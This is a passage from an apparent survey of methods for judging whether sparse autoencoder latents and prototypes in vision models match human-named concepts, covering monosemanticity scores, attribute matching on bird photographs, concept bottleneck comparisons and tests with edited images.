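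When people judged which of two sets of images was more focused, their choice matched the MS in 82.8% of cases. This supports the score as a measure of visual similarity, but not of any particular name. The MS also depends on the dataset. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types of SAE on image patches from three datasets, using three encoders. For all nine pairings of SAE type and encoder, the average MS was higher on CUB than on the two datasets of general photographs. Bird photographs already resemble one another, so the higher scores do not necessarily mean that the bird latents were clearer.

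### Descriptions written by language models

A language model that accepts images can describe a latent without a predefined word list. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, show GPT-4.1 a group of images that activate a latent and a group that don't, and ask for a short label for the difference. To test the label, they show GPT-4.1 up to 200 new images, half of which activate the latent, and ask which ones the label fits. They compute an F1 score from the answers; guessing would score about 50%.

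More images gave better descriptions. On computer-generated faces, F1 rose from 48.2% with one example of each kind to 60.9% with 24. On microscope images of tissue, a random sample from above the 40th percentile of activations led to an F1 of 69.9%, compared with 63.6% for the most strongly activating images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that these images are often outliers. For instance, a latent for weakly stained tissue may respond most to an empty slide.

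Testing a latent's description on equal numbers of activating and non-activating images makes the description look more specific than it is. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and its description fits 80 of those and 10% of the rest. In a balanced test, the latent would be active on 89% of the photographs that fit the description. Over the full set, the figure would be 7%, because the description also fits 990 photographs on which the latent is inactive.

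Chiaburu and colleagues borrow a test from language-model research that also accounts for activation strength. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have one model caption every square. A second model, Gemma, takes the captions and the latent's activations and proposes a concept. It then uses that concept to predict the latent's activations from the captions of other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

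The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 SAEs. Shuffling the captions as a control reduced it from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions carry relevant information. But they also lose some of that information, so a low score may reflect a vague caption rather than an unclear latent.

The correlations were unrelated to the MS. The SAE with the highest average correlation, 0.43, had an average MS of only 0.001. Chiaburu and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs, and two of their three SAE types were barely sparse, with a fifth or half of their latents active at once. Even so, a high correlation is no reason to expect a high MS, or the reverse.

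*From Activation to Intervention* uses a harder test. For each of 1,000 latents, it picks five pairs of images that have similar embeddings but activate the latent very differently. A language model then has to say which image in each pair activates the latent more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given only a written description of the latent, GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly in 71% to 74% of cases on ImageNet but in only 59% on CUB. Showing it the latent's top images instead raised the CUB figure to between 63% and 64%, although the same model had written the descriptions from such images. The descriptions evidently leave out much of what distinguishes one bird latent from another.

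### Generating pairs that differ in one concept

Real photographs rarely differ in just one respect, so Meissen and colleagues tried to generate pairs that do. They start from the embedding z of a real image and move it along the concept's direction v until the concept's activation a(z) reaches a chosen target a*:

z* = z + v (a* − a(z)) / ‖v‖²

They do this once with a high target and once with a low one. A diffusion model trained to turn embeddings into pictures then generates an image of each version. For a latent that represents glasses, the result should be the same face with and without them. GPT-4.1 describes the latent from several such pairs, and the test on real images stays the same.

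| Images used to write the description | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating images only | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Activating and random other images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

The pairs helped on faces and hurt elsewhere. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept, since glasses and hats can be removed from a face, but it is unclear what a satellite image of open water should show without the water. Even on faces, pairs did worse than random images (64.7% against 66.9%) when another model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the descriptions. For 281 of the 512 face latents, neither pairs nor random images led to an F1 above 75%.

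*From Activation to Intervention* also generates pictures by changing one latent's contribution to the patch embeddings. Raising the latent associated with pale tail feathers made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents colour rather than pose. Adding such pictures to the strongest and weakest real images improved the model's choices in seven of eight comparisons, though only from 70.3% to 71.4% on CUB with DINOv3. The pictures are also not fully reliable evidence, because patch latents responded to the intervention in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

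A wrong description can also pass these tests. Meissen and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the measured F1 is c × φ, where φ is how well the latent tracks its true concept and c is how closely the true concept and the described one coincide. Suppose a latent described as "hooked beak" tracks long, narrow wings with an F1 of 0.95. If 90% of the birds with either trait also have the other, the wrong description scores about 0.86. An accurate description of a latent that tracks its concept less closely could score the same. Telling the two cases apart requires images in which beaks and wings vary independently, or separate labels for each, like the annotations Klotz and colleagues use.

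## Matching autoencoder latents to annotated attributes

Klotz and colleagues score SAEs against CUB's attribute labels and COCO's object labels. Their procedure starts from an attribute and searches the dictionary for the latent that fits it best, whereas the naming methods start from a latent and look for a word. Because CUB labels beaks and wings separately, it can be used to detect a latent that is called "hooked beak" but tracks long wings.

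### One latent for each attribute

Klotz and colleagues treat a latent as on for an image if its activation is above zero, and off otherwise. This turns each latent into a list of ones and zeros, like an attribute's labels. For each attribute, they compute the F1 score of every latent and keep the highest.

Suppose an attribute is present in images 1 to 5 and the dictionary has three latents.

| Latent | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
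|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The attribute's match is A, with a score of 0.75.

Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore how strongly a latent fires, so that a latent that fires weakly for one concept and strongly for another scores badly. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strengths. It did about as well on COCO with small and moderate dictionaries, but its scores on CUB were close to zero.

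The latent that best matches an attribute may match another attribute even better. Suppose ten photographs show a yellow head and five of those also show a yellow crown. A latent that is active on all ten and on two other photographs scores 0.59 for "yellow crown" and 0.91 for "yellow head". If no other latent in the dictionary scores higher for "yellow crown", this one is still the match for that attribute, but "yellow head" is the better name for it.

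Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured this kind of disagreement on artificial data with overlapping concepts. They took the latents selected for each concept and checked which concept those latents fitted best. The best fit was a different concept in 80% to 83% of cases when the region shared by a concept's latents also contained all of another concept. This happened in only 3% to 5% of cases for concepts that lay inside another concept's region but whose own region contained no other concept.

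### Groups of latents joined by OR

An autoencoder can split one attribute across several latents, none of which scores well alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each attribute to a small group of latents, which counts as active if any latent in it is active. They build the group greedily, adding one latent at a time.

In the example, the search first picks A, which leaves images 4 and 5 unexplained. It then scores the other latents against those two images only. B gets an F1 of 0.80 and C gets 0.25, so the search adds B to the group. Together, A and B are active on images 1 to 6, with a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91. Adding C would lower the F1 to 0.77, so the search stops.

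Choosing the two latents with the highest individual scores would have paired A with C. Since C is active wherever A is, that pair scores 0.73, which is worse than A alone. Choosing latents by individual score also did worse on real SAEs. For a Matryoshka SAE trained on COCO, greedily chosen groups of up to ten latents scored 0.34 with 256 latents in the dictionary and 0.40 with 2,048, while the ten best individual latents scored 0.08 and 0.16. All four scores have a chance baseline subtracted.

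When choosing each new member, Klotz and colleagues recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 0.5, A scores 0.88 and C scores 0.69, a much wider gap than before. Precision matters more at this stage because adding later members to the group can recover missing images but can't remove false alarms. The group's final score is still the ordinary F1.

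Their default limit is three latents per group. When they raised it to 20 for one SAE on CUB, half of the attributes used no more than five, and very few used more than ten. They suggest that an attribute needing more than ten latents has not been properly learned.

### When the pieces need AND

Joining latents by OR fixes the "red wing" split described earlier, but not the "striped belly" one, where one latent tracks stripes and another tracks bellies. Suppose images 1 to 5 show striped bellies, the stripe latent is also active on three striped wings, and the belly latent is also active on four plain bellies. The stripe latent alone scores 0.77. Joining the two by OR would lower the score to 0.59, while requiring both to be active would raise it to 1. One formula in the paper by Klotz and colleagues shows AND, but their algorithm uses OR, so here it would keep the stripe latent alone, with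 a score of 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues combine latents with a logical AND. They trained SAEs on DINOv3 embeddings of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, ranked the latents by their F1 for a class, and assigned an image to the class only if all of the top few latents were active. For the tench, a fish, combining five latents of an SAE with an L1 penalty raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. Among SAEs with this penalty, combining more than one latent gave the best score for 13 of 15 concepts (these ten classes and five different star ratings of written reviews). When TopK SAEs were included, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15.

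Zhang and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in the embedding space, so the region where several latents are active at once is convex with flat sides. They prove that such a group can match a concept exactly only if no other image lies within the convex hull of the concept's images, the smallest convex region that contains them. If a plain-bellied bird's embedding lies among those of striped-bellied birds, no group of latents joined by AND can separate it from them. A TopK latent has a more complicated boundary because it also switches off when enough other latents have higher values. One TopK latent can therefore pick out a region that would otherwise take several latents, but the images it responds to depend on the other latents.

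In the proof, the boundaries can go anywhere, but training may not put them where they are needed to identify an attribute. These tests also used whole classes, which are easier to pick out than attributes of a bird's parts. Nobody in this comparison tried AND groups on CUB's attributes, so it is unclear how much joining latents by OR contributes to low scores there.

### Subtracting an untrained baseline

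Larger dictionaries have an advantage here, as they did with the best MonoSemanticity scores, because the best match tends to improve with size even if none of the latents means anything. If each meaningless latent independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding some F1 for a given attribute, the chance that at least one does is 12% with 128 latents and 98% with 4,096.

Klotz and colleagues correct for this by matching an untrained SAE to the attributes in the same way and subtracting its average score:

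corrected score = average F1 of the trained SAE − average F1 of an untrained SAE

Suppose a hypothetical dictionary of 128 latents averaged 0.40 trained and 0.20 untrained. Its corrected score would be the difference, 0.20. A dictionary of 4,096 latents with averages of 0.45 and 0.30 would have a higher raw score but a corrected score of only 0.15. In the actual experiments, the untrained score rose steadily with dictionary size on both datasets and with both encoders.

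The correction also accounts for selecting and scoring latents on the same labels, since the untrained SAE has the same advantage. It removes slightly more than the effect of chance, because an untrained latent is a random direction through real embeddings and still tends to give similar images similar activations. A corrected score of 0.34 therefore means that the F1 is 0.34 higher than the untrained SAE's.

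### Scores across types and sizes

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. All except JumpReLU had 32 active latents per image, because a CUB photograph has 32 attributes on average.

Groups of up to three latents matched attributes better than single latents for every type of SAE, on both datasets. On CUB, the advantage was larger with DINOv2, where single latents scored low at every size. Scores were higher on COCO than on CUB, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to COCO having fewer and more distinct categories.

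Every SAE scored well below a linear probe. The probes had the advantage of training on the attribute labels, but the gap still shows that the embeddings contained much more information about the attributes than the latents isolated.

The effect of dictionary size depended on the dataset and the type of SAE. On CUB with CLIP, the corrected score was highest at 256 latents for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK, while JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. On COCO, larger dictionaries mostly matched or outperformed smaller ones. With a dictionary of 1,024 latents on CUB, TopK scored highest when 16 or 32 latents were active, and its score fell sharply when more were active.

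Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes partly because of these results, but their set-up limits how widely the advice applies. They trained the SAEs on the training images of CUB and COCO, the same datasets that supplied the labels, which makes a good match more likely. The CUB SAEs therefore learned from only about 6,000 photographs. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the error in rebuilding new photographs rose with size, which they take as a sign of overfitting. The decline at larger sizes could therefore come from having too few images rather than too many latents.

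Some of the dictionaries are also unusually small for SAEs. CLIP's embeddings have at least 768 dimensions, so the three smallest sizes have fewer latents than the embedding has dimensions. BatchTopK and Matryoshka reached their best CUB scores at these sizes, with 256 or 512 latents. That is weak evidence about the right size for a dictionary like PatchSAE's, which has 49,152 latents and was trained on ImageNet.

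### Do the scores tell trained from untrained?

A measure of interpretability should be lower for an untrained SAE than for a trained one. Klotz and colleagues checked this for the matching score by comparing trained SAEs, an untrained TopK SAE and random activations, all with CLIP. They used the uncorrected score because the corrected one already subtracts the untrained result.

| Measure | What it is based on | Result |
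|---|---|---|
| Matching, single latents or groups | F1 against human labels | clearly lower for untrained and random |
| MonoSemanticity score | similarity of the images that activate a latent | little difference on either dataset |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | how well latents predict labelled attributes | little difference on CUB, a drop on COCO |
| CKNNA | whether images keep the same nearest neighbours | lower for random, but higher for untrained than for trained |

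TAPAScore, their test with images edited to change one attribute, gave the sharpest separation. CKNNA failed because random directions can preserve the distances between embeddings even if no single direction represents a concept. The poor result for the MonoSemanticity score is more troubling because researchers use that score to argue that latents are clearer than neurons.

However, the check tested averages over whole SAEs, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the two monosemanticity scores were designed for individual latents. A score that fails as an average can still help a user find the clearest latents in one dictionary. The trained condition also pooled all four SAE types and all six sizes, while the untrained one used only TopK. The check is therefore coarse, but a high average MonoSemanticity score without an untrained baseline is still weak evidence.

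### Comparing a dictionary with a concept bottleneck model

Rocchi and colleagues use people's labels indirectly. They train a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on the labels and compare its concepts with an SAE's latents. Both models have a direction in the embedding space for each concept and combine these directions using nonnegative weights. Rocchi and colleagues call the set of all vectors a model can build this way its concept cone. In two dimensions, the cone of two directions is the wedge between them.

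If an SAE has captured the human-named concepts, the CBM's directions should lie in or near the SAE's cone. To test this, they rebuild each CBM direction v from the SAE's directions, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and call the result v̂. Coverage is the share of the squared length that they recover:

coverage = Σ ‖v̂‖² / Σ ‖v‖²

Coverage can be high even when no single latent matches a concept. For example, the arrows (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) add up to (1, 0), so their cone contains that direction, although each arrow points 60 degrees away from it. Rocchi and colleagues therefore add other measures. Direction alignment is the correlation between each latent's direction and the most similar CBM direction, averaged over latents. Activation alignment is the same average, computed from activations across images instead of directions. R² measures how well a linear formula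 predicts all the CBM's concept scores from all the SAE's activations.

They also compute an F1 score for each image. They take the image's 20 most active latents, match each to the CBM concept whose activations correlate most with it, and compare these matched concepts with the CBM's 20 strongest concepts for that image.

The table gives their results for CUB with a ResNet-50 encoder and a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents. The last column gives the results for a CBM with random weights.

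| Measure | Trained SAE | Random SAE | Trained SAE, random CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| R² | 0.957 | 0.850 | 0.707 |
| Top-20 F1 | 0.092 | 0.060 | 0.011 |
| Direction and activation alignment, averaged | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.040 |

The random SAE has higher coverage because its directions are spread throughout the space, while training concentrates them where the embeddings lie, which narrows the cone. Rocchi and colleagues measured how well each SAE's cone covered the other's directions. The random cone covered 0.52 of the trained SAE's directions, while the trained cone covered only 0.10 of the random SAE's. They also prove that a cone that contains another must recover everything the smaller one does. Because 0.52 is far from full containment, the proof illustrates the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

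This complicates their comparison of SAE types. They favour JumpReLU and L1 SAEs partly because these reached a coverage of 0.73 in the same setting, compared with 0.25 for TopK, but a random dictionary also beats TopK on coverage. JumpReLU and L1 did have better alignment, though their top-20 F1 was lower (0.073 against 0.093).

A high R² is weak evidence that individual latents match concepts, because the formula can draw on every latent at once. Rocchi and colleagues prove this with latents that each mix all the concepts. If each latent is the sum of 100 independent concepts plus a tiny extra amount of one of them, a linear formula can undo the mixing exactly, so R² is 1, yet no latent correlates with any concept by more than about 0.1. In practice, even random latents reached an R² of 0.850.

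R² becomes uninformative with enough latents. On CUB, it reached 1.0000 with 8,192 latents on ResNet-50 and with 6,144 on DINOv2, probably because the formula had more adjustable weights than the 5,994 training images it had to fit. R² was more informative on ImageNet, which has far more images. There, the trained SAE on ResNet-50 scored 0.709 and the random one 0.318.

Training improved the top-20 F1 and the alignment scores only slightly. The CBM has 168 concepts, so choosing 20 at random would give an F1 of about 0.12, more than the trained SAE's 0.092. Several latents can translate into the same concept, which shortens the SAE's list and lowers its score, but the score still does not indicate close agreement. With a vision transformer in place of ResNet-50, average alignment was 0.0922 for the trained SAE and 0.0919 for the random one.

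Low alignment is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because the score averages over thousands of latents, most of which have no counterpart among the 168 attributes. Klotz and colleagues look for the best latent for each attribute, so latents that match nothing don't lower their score. Rocchi and colleagues also use a version of alignment that averages each latent's 20 highest correlations. In that version, a latent that correlated perfectly with one attribute and not at all with the others would score only 0.05.

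The CBM is an imperfect reference too. Rocchi and colleagues trained it on majority-voted labels, and Saralajew and colleagues found that wing and tail concepts trained on such labels can rely on the head. An SAE latent that matches the CBM's "striped wing" concept may share that error. Scoring latents against the labels themselves avoids this problem.

### Do latents form sensible hierarchies?

Human-named concepts are nested. Every rooster is a chicken and every chicken is a bird, so a latent for birds should be active whenever a latent for roosters is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs behave this way. They trained six types of SAE on embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 and the multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B, using a large collection of captioned web images.

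Five of the six types have no explicit hierarchy, so Grandien and colleagues built one from the activations. One latent becomes the parent of another if it is active on at least 90% of the images that activate the child, weighting each image by how strongly it activates the child. They then checked, without using human labels, whether children were more specific than their parents, whether siblings were similar, and whether activations were consistent between levels. They measured specificity with the MonoSemanticity score. ImageNet's own class hierarchy supports that choice, since the child class scored higher than its parent in 94% of pairs.

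With CLIP, about a third of an ordinary TopK SAE's 6,144 latents fitted into a hierarchy, nearly all of it two levels deep. The children were generally more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. A Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries are meant to separate general concepts from detail, had fewer latents in its hierarchy and showed no clear step from general to specific.

Another Matryoshka design, which trains the same latents at several sparsity levels, produced deeper hierarchies. One divided birds into types, and chickens further into roosters, hens and eggs. It also put angels under birds, probably because of their wings. Another placed swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". That grouping makes sense only through the English word, so it reflects CLIP's training on captions. Some of the depth may be repetition, however, because about 1,700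 of the roughly 3,300 latents in this SAE's hierarchy had an intersection over union above 0.5 with a sibling.

Building the hierarchy into the SAE didn't solve the problem. One design gave each of 361 parent latents exactly 16 children. Parents and children were active together as intended, but many children had no recognisable theme.

Grandien and colleagues also identified a gradual form of absorption, in which a "yellow belly" latent weakens as the goldfinch latent strengthens, rather than switching off for goldfinches as described earlier. Every type of SAE for which they could build a hierarchy had many groups with this pattern. On-or-off matching doesn't detect it, because a weakened latent still counts as active. Reading an activation as the strength of the evidence could therefore be misleading, since the most obvious goldfinch could get the lowest score for a yellow belly.

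### What a low match can mean

A low score for an attribute may reflect a poor dictionary, poor labels, or a latent that groups the images differently from the annotators. The linear probes help to distinguish these causes. They use the same noisy labels as the SAEs, so label noise alone is unlikely to explain why every SAE scores well below them. If a probe predicts an attribute well but no group of latents does, the embedding contains the information and the dictionary has failed to isolate it. If the probe also does badly, the problem is more likely to be in the labels or the encoder.

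The probes may score slightly higher because they can learn quirks in the labels. For example, an annotator might habitually call one species' plain breast "striped", and a probe can learn this from the labels, which SAE training doesn't use. The gap between the probes and the SAE latents therefore overstates the SAE's failure to match the attributes, by an unknown amount.

Looking at the images helps with individual attributes. Klotz and colleagues inspected the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents of a TopK SAE, and found a different explanation each time:

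| Attribute | What the photographs showed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Purple underparts | no purple underparts | too few examples for the SAE to learn from |
| Striped breast | mostly striped breasts, one clearly mislabelled | wrong labels |
| Orange upperparts | orange birds, three with the orange underneath | the latent tracks the colour but not its location |
| Sports ball | tennis scenes, one with no ball in sight | the latent tracks the setting |

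Wrong labels make the striped-breast latent score lower than it should. The orange latent is harder to judge. It is a poor detector of orange upperparts, but it may represent "orange bird", a reasonable concept that CUB doesn't label. Its low score rules out the name "orange upperparts" but doesn't settle whether the latent represents a coherent concept.

Alignment scores depend on the list of named concepts as well as on the SAE. Using photographs of huskies and wolves, Rocchi and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and cut the CBM from 70 concepts to 10. Direction alignment fell from 0.076 to 0.050 and activation alignment from 0.077 to 0.055, so a low score can come from a short list of labels. Part of the difference is chance, though, since a latent is more likely to resemble one of 70 concepts than one of 10.

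### Concepts that nobody has named

These results suggest using SAEs to look for concepts nobody has labeled. A linear probe is better at detecting an attribute that is already known and labeled, but it can't discover new ones. An SAE learns thousands of concepts without labels, and the interesting ones may be those that match no annotated attribute. Scoring an SAE against CUB's attributes misses these, because it measures how well the SAE recovers concepts people have already named.

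Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim go further in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), arguing that models have concepts for which people lack words. Zhang and colleagues cite this argument, and in their own framework they define a latent's concept as the set of inputs that activate it. Under this definition, a latent that seems to mix unrelated things might represent one coherent concept that human vocabulary splits in two.

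Their clearest example comes from SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, where they looked for latents that represent the first letter of a word. Only 5% of the letters had a latent whose activating words closely matched the words beginning with that letter. The latent for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that it represents roughly "the letter near the start". It would look like a poor detector if judged against the label "starts with b", but it follows a regular pattern that nobody had thought to label.

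They also found new concepts by combining latents. For example, the words that activated both a latent for ancient names and one for outdated words had to do with ancient things and fossils. A simple rule described 31% of such overlaps well. Other overlaps had no meaning, even when the two latents were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict. They also trained image SAEs without any pictures of tench and found that combinations of latents could still partly detect the fish. This is some evidence that a dictionary can represent things outside its training images, although the fish was new only to the SAE and already had a name.

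An unmatched latent could also be an accident of training. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of their unmatched latents capture backgrounds or simple visual properties, but they did not test this. If any unmatched latent can be called an undiscovered concept, a low score can never count against it, so the claim needs separate evidence. A reasonable minimum is that the latent reappears in other training runs and that somebody can write a rule that predicts which new images activate it.

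A rule for a latent has to be tested on ordinary data as well as on a selected sample. Zhang and colleagues' rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out words, but its F1 over the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

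## Changing one attribute in the image to test a label

Matching latents to annotated photographs cannot separate attributes that usually occur together. Suppose 100 photographs show a spotted breast, 100 show brown wings, and 90 show both. A latent that is active on exactly the brown-winged birds has an F1 of 1 for "brown wing" and 0.90 for "spotted breast". For a latent that is active on exactly the spotted birds, the two scores are swapped. With labels as noisy as CUB's, this gap is too small to determine which name is right, and adding more photographs with the same mix of birds would not help.

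Editing a photograph can show whether a latent represents spots or brown wings. If somebody removes the spots and leaves the wings brown, a latent for spots should stop activating and a latent for brown wings should stay active. Researchers tried this kind of test on prototypes several years before they tried it on SAEs.

### Altering hue, shape and texture

The patch that illustrates a prototype has a colour, a shape and a texture, and ProtoPNet's similarity score doesn't show which of them produced a match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) tests this by altering the photographs and measuring how far the score falls.

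They trained a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes on CUB and made five altered copies of each photograph. The first copy has shifted hues, and the next two have less saturation and less contrast. In the fourth, a wave-like displacement of the pixels bends the shapes, and in the fifth, a denoising filter smooths away fine texture. The importance of a property for one photograph is

importance = similarity to the original − similarity to the altered copy

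Both similarities are measured at the same patch, so a better match elsewhere in the altered copy doesn't affect the comparison. Nauta and colleagues also tuned the five changes until each moved the embeddings by the same average distance. Otherwise a drastic change in hue would have looked more important than a mild change in texture.

To describe a prototype in general, they averaged its importance scores over all training photographs, weighting each photograph by its similarity to the prototype before any change. Suppose a prototype has a similarity of 4 to a photograph that contains its part and 1 to a photograph that doesn't. If changing the hue lowers the first similarity by 1 and the second by 0.1, the plain average of the two drops is 0.55, but the weighted average is 0.82.

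The importance of hue varied most between prototypes, while saturation and contrast were only moderately important for any of them. Some results contradicted the name that the prototype's patch suggested. One patch showed webbed feet, but hue mattered most and shape hardly mattered. The most similar photographs of other species supported the name "red feet". Another patch showed a red eye, but its hue mattered little, and the prototype also matched black-eyed birds. The matching birds shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye.

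Nauta and colleagues had no ground truth to check these scores against, since nobody knows in advance what a prototype responds to. They warn that the changes may interact, because denoising can slightly alter shapes, and that extreme changes could make the network behave erratically. They report that the scores did not differ significantly between training and test photographs, but their t-test p-values are small enough that they would normally indicate a difference, so that check is hard to interpret.

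The scores are also too coarse to confirm an attribute label. Pach and colleagues, who designed LucidPPN, object that "color is important" does not specify which colour. A high score for hue supports the label "red feet" only when combined with the photographs. Each change also affects the whole picture, so the drop may come partly from pixels outside the patch.

### Noise and compression

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested image changes that people barely notice. They argue that a prototype explanation makes sense only if the network and people agree on which patches look similar. One of their two experiments on ProtoPNet challenges the assumption that patches the network treats as similar also look similar to people, and the other challenges the reverse.

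In the first, they took a correctly classified photograph in which a bird's-head prototype matched the head. They then added noise calculated to lower the similarity there and raise it on the stomach, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The picture looked the same, and the network still classified it correctly, but the head prototype now matched the stomach, with a higher score than before.

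Hoffmann and colleagues tested the attack on 200 correctly classified test photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. An attack counted as successful if any one of the five prototypes moved to any other patch, so these figures may overstate how often a match becomes absurd. Training on noisy images cut the success rate to 34% for ResNet-18 and 27% for ResNet-34, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively.

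The second experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in a picture. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, to 20% quality. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals. As a remedy, they trained other networks on images that each had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever the species.

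| Encoder | Half the species compressed in training: matching test set | Same network: original test set | Random compression in training: matching test set | Same network: original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets, so the whole drop in the first two columns comes from the species whose photographs were compressed. If accuracy was initially about equal in the two halves, it fell from roughly 80% to between 9% and 18% on those species. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression traces to identify the species.

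Looking at the prototypes did not reveal this dependence on compression. In the examples Hoffmann and colleagues show, a prototype matched a sensible part of a compressed bird, but its similarity dropped sharply on the uncompressed version of the same photograph, and different prototypes often became the best matches. A user who named the first prototype after the bird part in its patch would have missed that its similarity also depended on compression. Random compression made the similarities much steadier but did not fully solve the problem.

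Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a "call for caution" and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They consider the noise result unsurprising, since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to crafted noise. The compression result matters more in practice, because training images often come from several sources with different cameras or file settings. It is still a demanding test, because compression reliably indicated the species in their data, so relying on it greatly helped the network classify the images.

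### What later prototype designs did

PIP-Net includes a similar test in training, where its alignment loss compares two altered copies of each picture. This should make the prototypes more stable under the kinds of alteration used in training, though not necessarily under others. Schlinge and colleagues explain that the loss also removes the need to project prototypes onto training patches. Without that projection, users have to work out a prototype's meaning from the pictures that activate it.

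LucidPPN has a separate colour branch, so a user can judge the role of colour without altering any pictures. The explanation also shows which colour is involved, using a colour bar sampled from the ten best-matching patches. The bar appears next to five greyscale and five coloured patches.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype networks and concludes that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved. Some designs illustrate each prototype with several patches instead of one, but the user still has to guess what the patches have in common. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a new attack on the explanations, in which an attacker replaces a network's prototypes with chosen patches from unrelated images.

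### Generating birds with one unusual attribute

Testing a label such as "spotted breast" requires a more specific edit than a change of hue or texture. Image generators can make such edits, but they tend to give birds their usual appearance. For example, the generator FLUX draws an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) got around this by generating two pictures at once from the same random noise. One prompt describes the blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other a bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, the method averages the two pictures wherever they are similar, which carries the yellow crown over to the blue jay. It then gradually lets the pictures develop separately and discards the second one.

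The SUB benchmark has 38,400 generated pictures covering 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations of the two. It includes only species that FLUX draws reliably and attributes that a question-answering model recognises in real photographs. For each combination, FLUX generated 500 pictures, and SUB includes the 50 that the question-answering model scored as most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked 40 pictures for each attribute.

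Bader and colleagues used SUB to test concept bottleneck models. People identified the new attribute in 94.0% of cases, but the best model detected it in only 45.7%. One standard model was 95.9% accurate for these attributes on ordinary CUB photographs. On SUB, it detected the new attribute in 40.8% of cases and still predicted the replaced one in 48.4%. The CUB figure isn't directly comparable because it also counts attributes correctly judged absent. But the model's frequent predictions of the replaced attribute support Bader and colleagues' conclusion that such models infer attributes from the species they predict, not from what the picture shows.

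CLIP and similar encoders had a milder form of the problem. When choosing among an attribute's values, they picked the replaced value 18% to 27% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. This matters for SAEs because a latent can only respond to a change that the encoder registers.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

SUB doesn't show the same bird before and after a change, so Klotz and colleagues built a paired version, synCUB, from the same 33 species. They gave the image editor Flux2 a photograph to edit and a reference photograph of a bird with the desired attribute. They prompted it to change that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background the same.

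They checked the 3,063 edited pairs with a classifier trained to recognise CUB's attributes. It misclassified the attribute in one of the two pictures for 54% of the pairs. Four of the paper's authors reviewed those pairs and removed 130, leaving 2,933 pairs for 43 attributes.

To test whether the flags were informative, they mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs and reviewed them without knowing which were flagged. They rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, and concluded that about 10% of the pairs in synCUB may be faulty. The true share could be higher, because the first review had removed only about 8% of flagged pairs, compared with the 20.7% rejected in the blind review.

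The second dataset, synCOCO, uses everyday scenes. Its edits only remove objects, such as an umbrella or a car, because an added object would often look out of place. The editor often failed to remove an object completely. Of 9,000 edited pairs, 2,534 made it into the final set, and a person checked each one.

### Scoring the response

The score uses the groups of latents that Klotz and colleagues had already matched to each attribute on real photographs. A group counts as on if at least one of its latents is active. For each pair, the response is 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the attribute that the edit adds and Δ_rem for the one it removes. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score is

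TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

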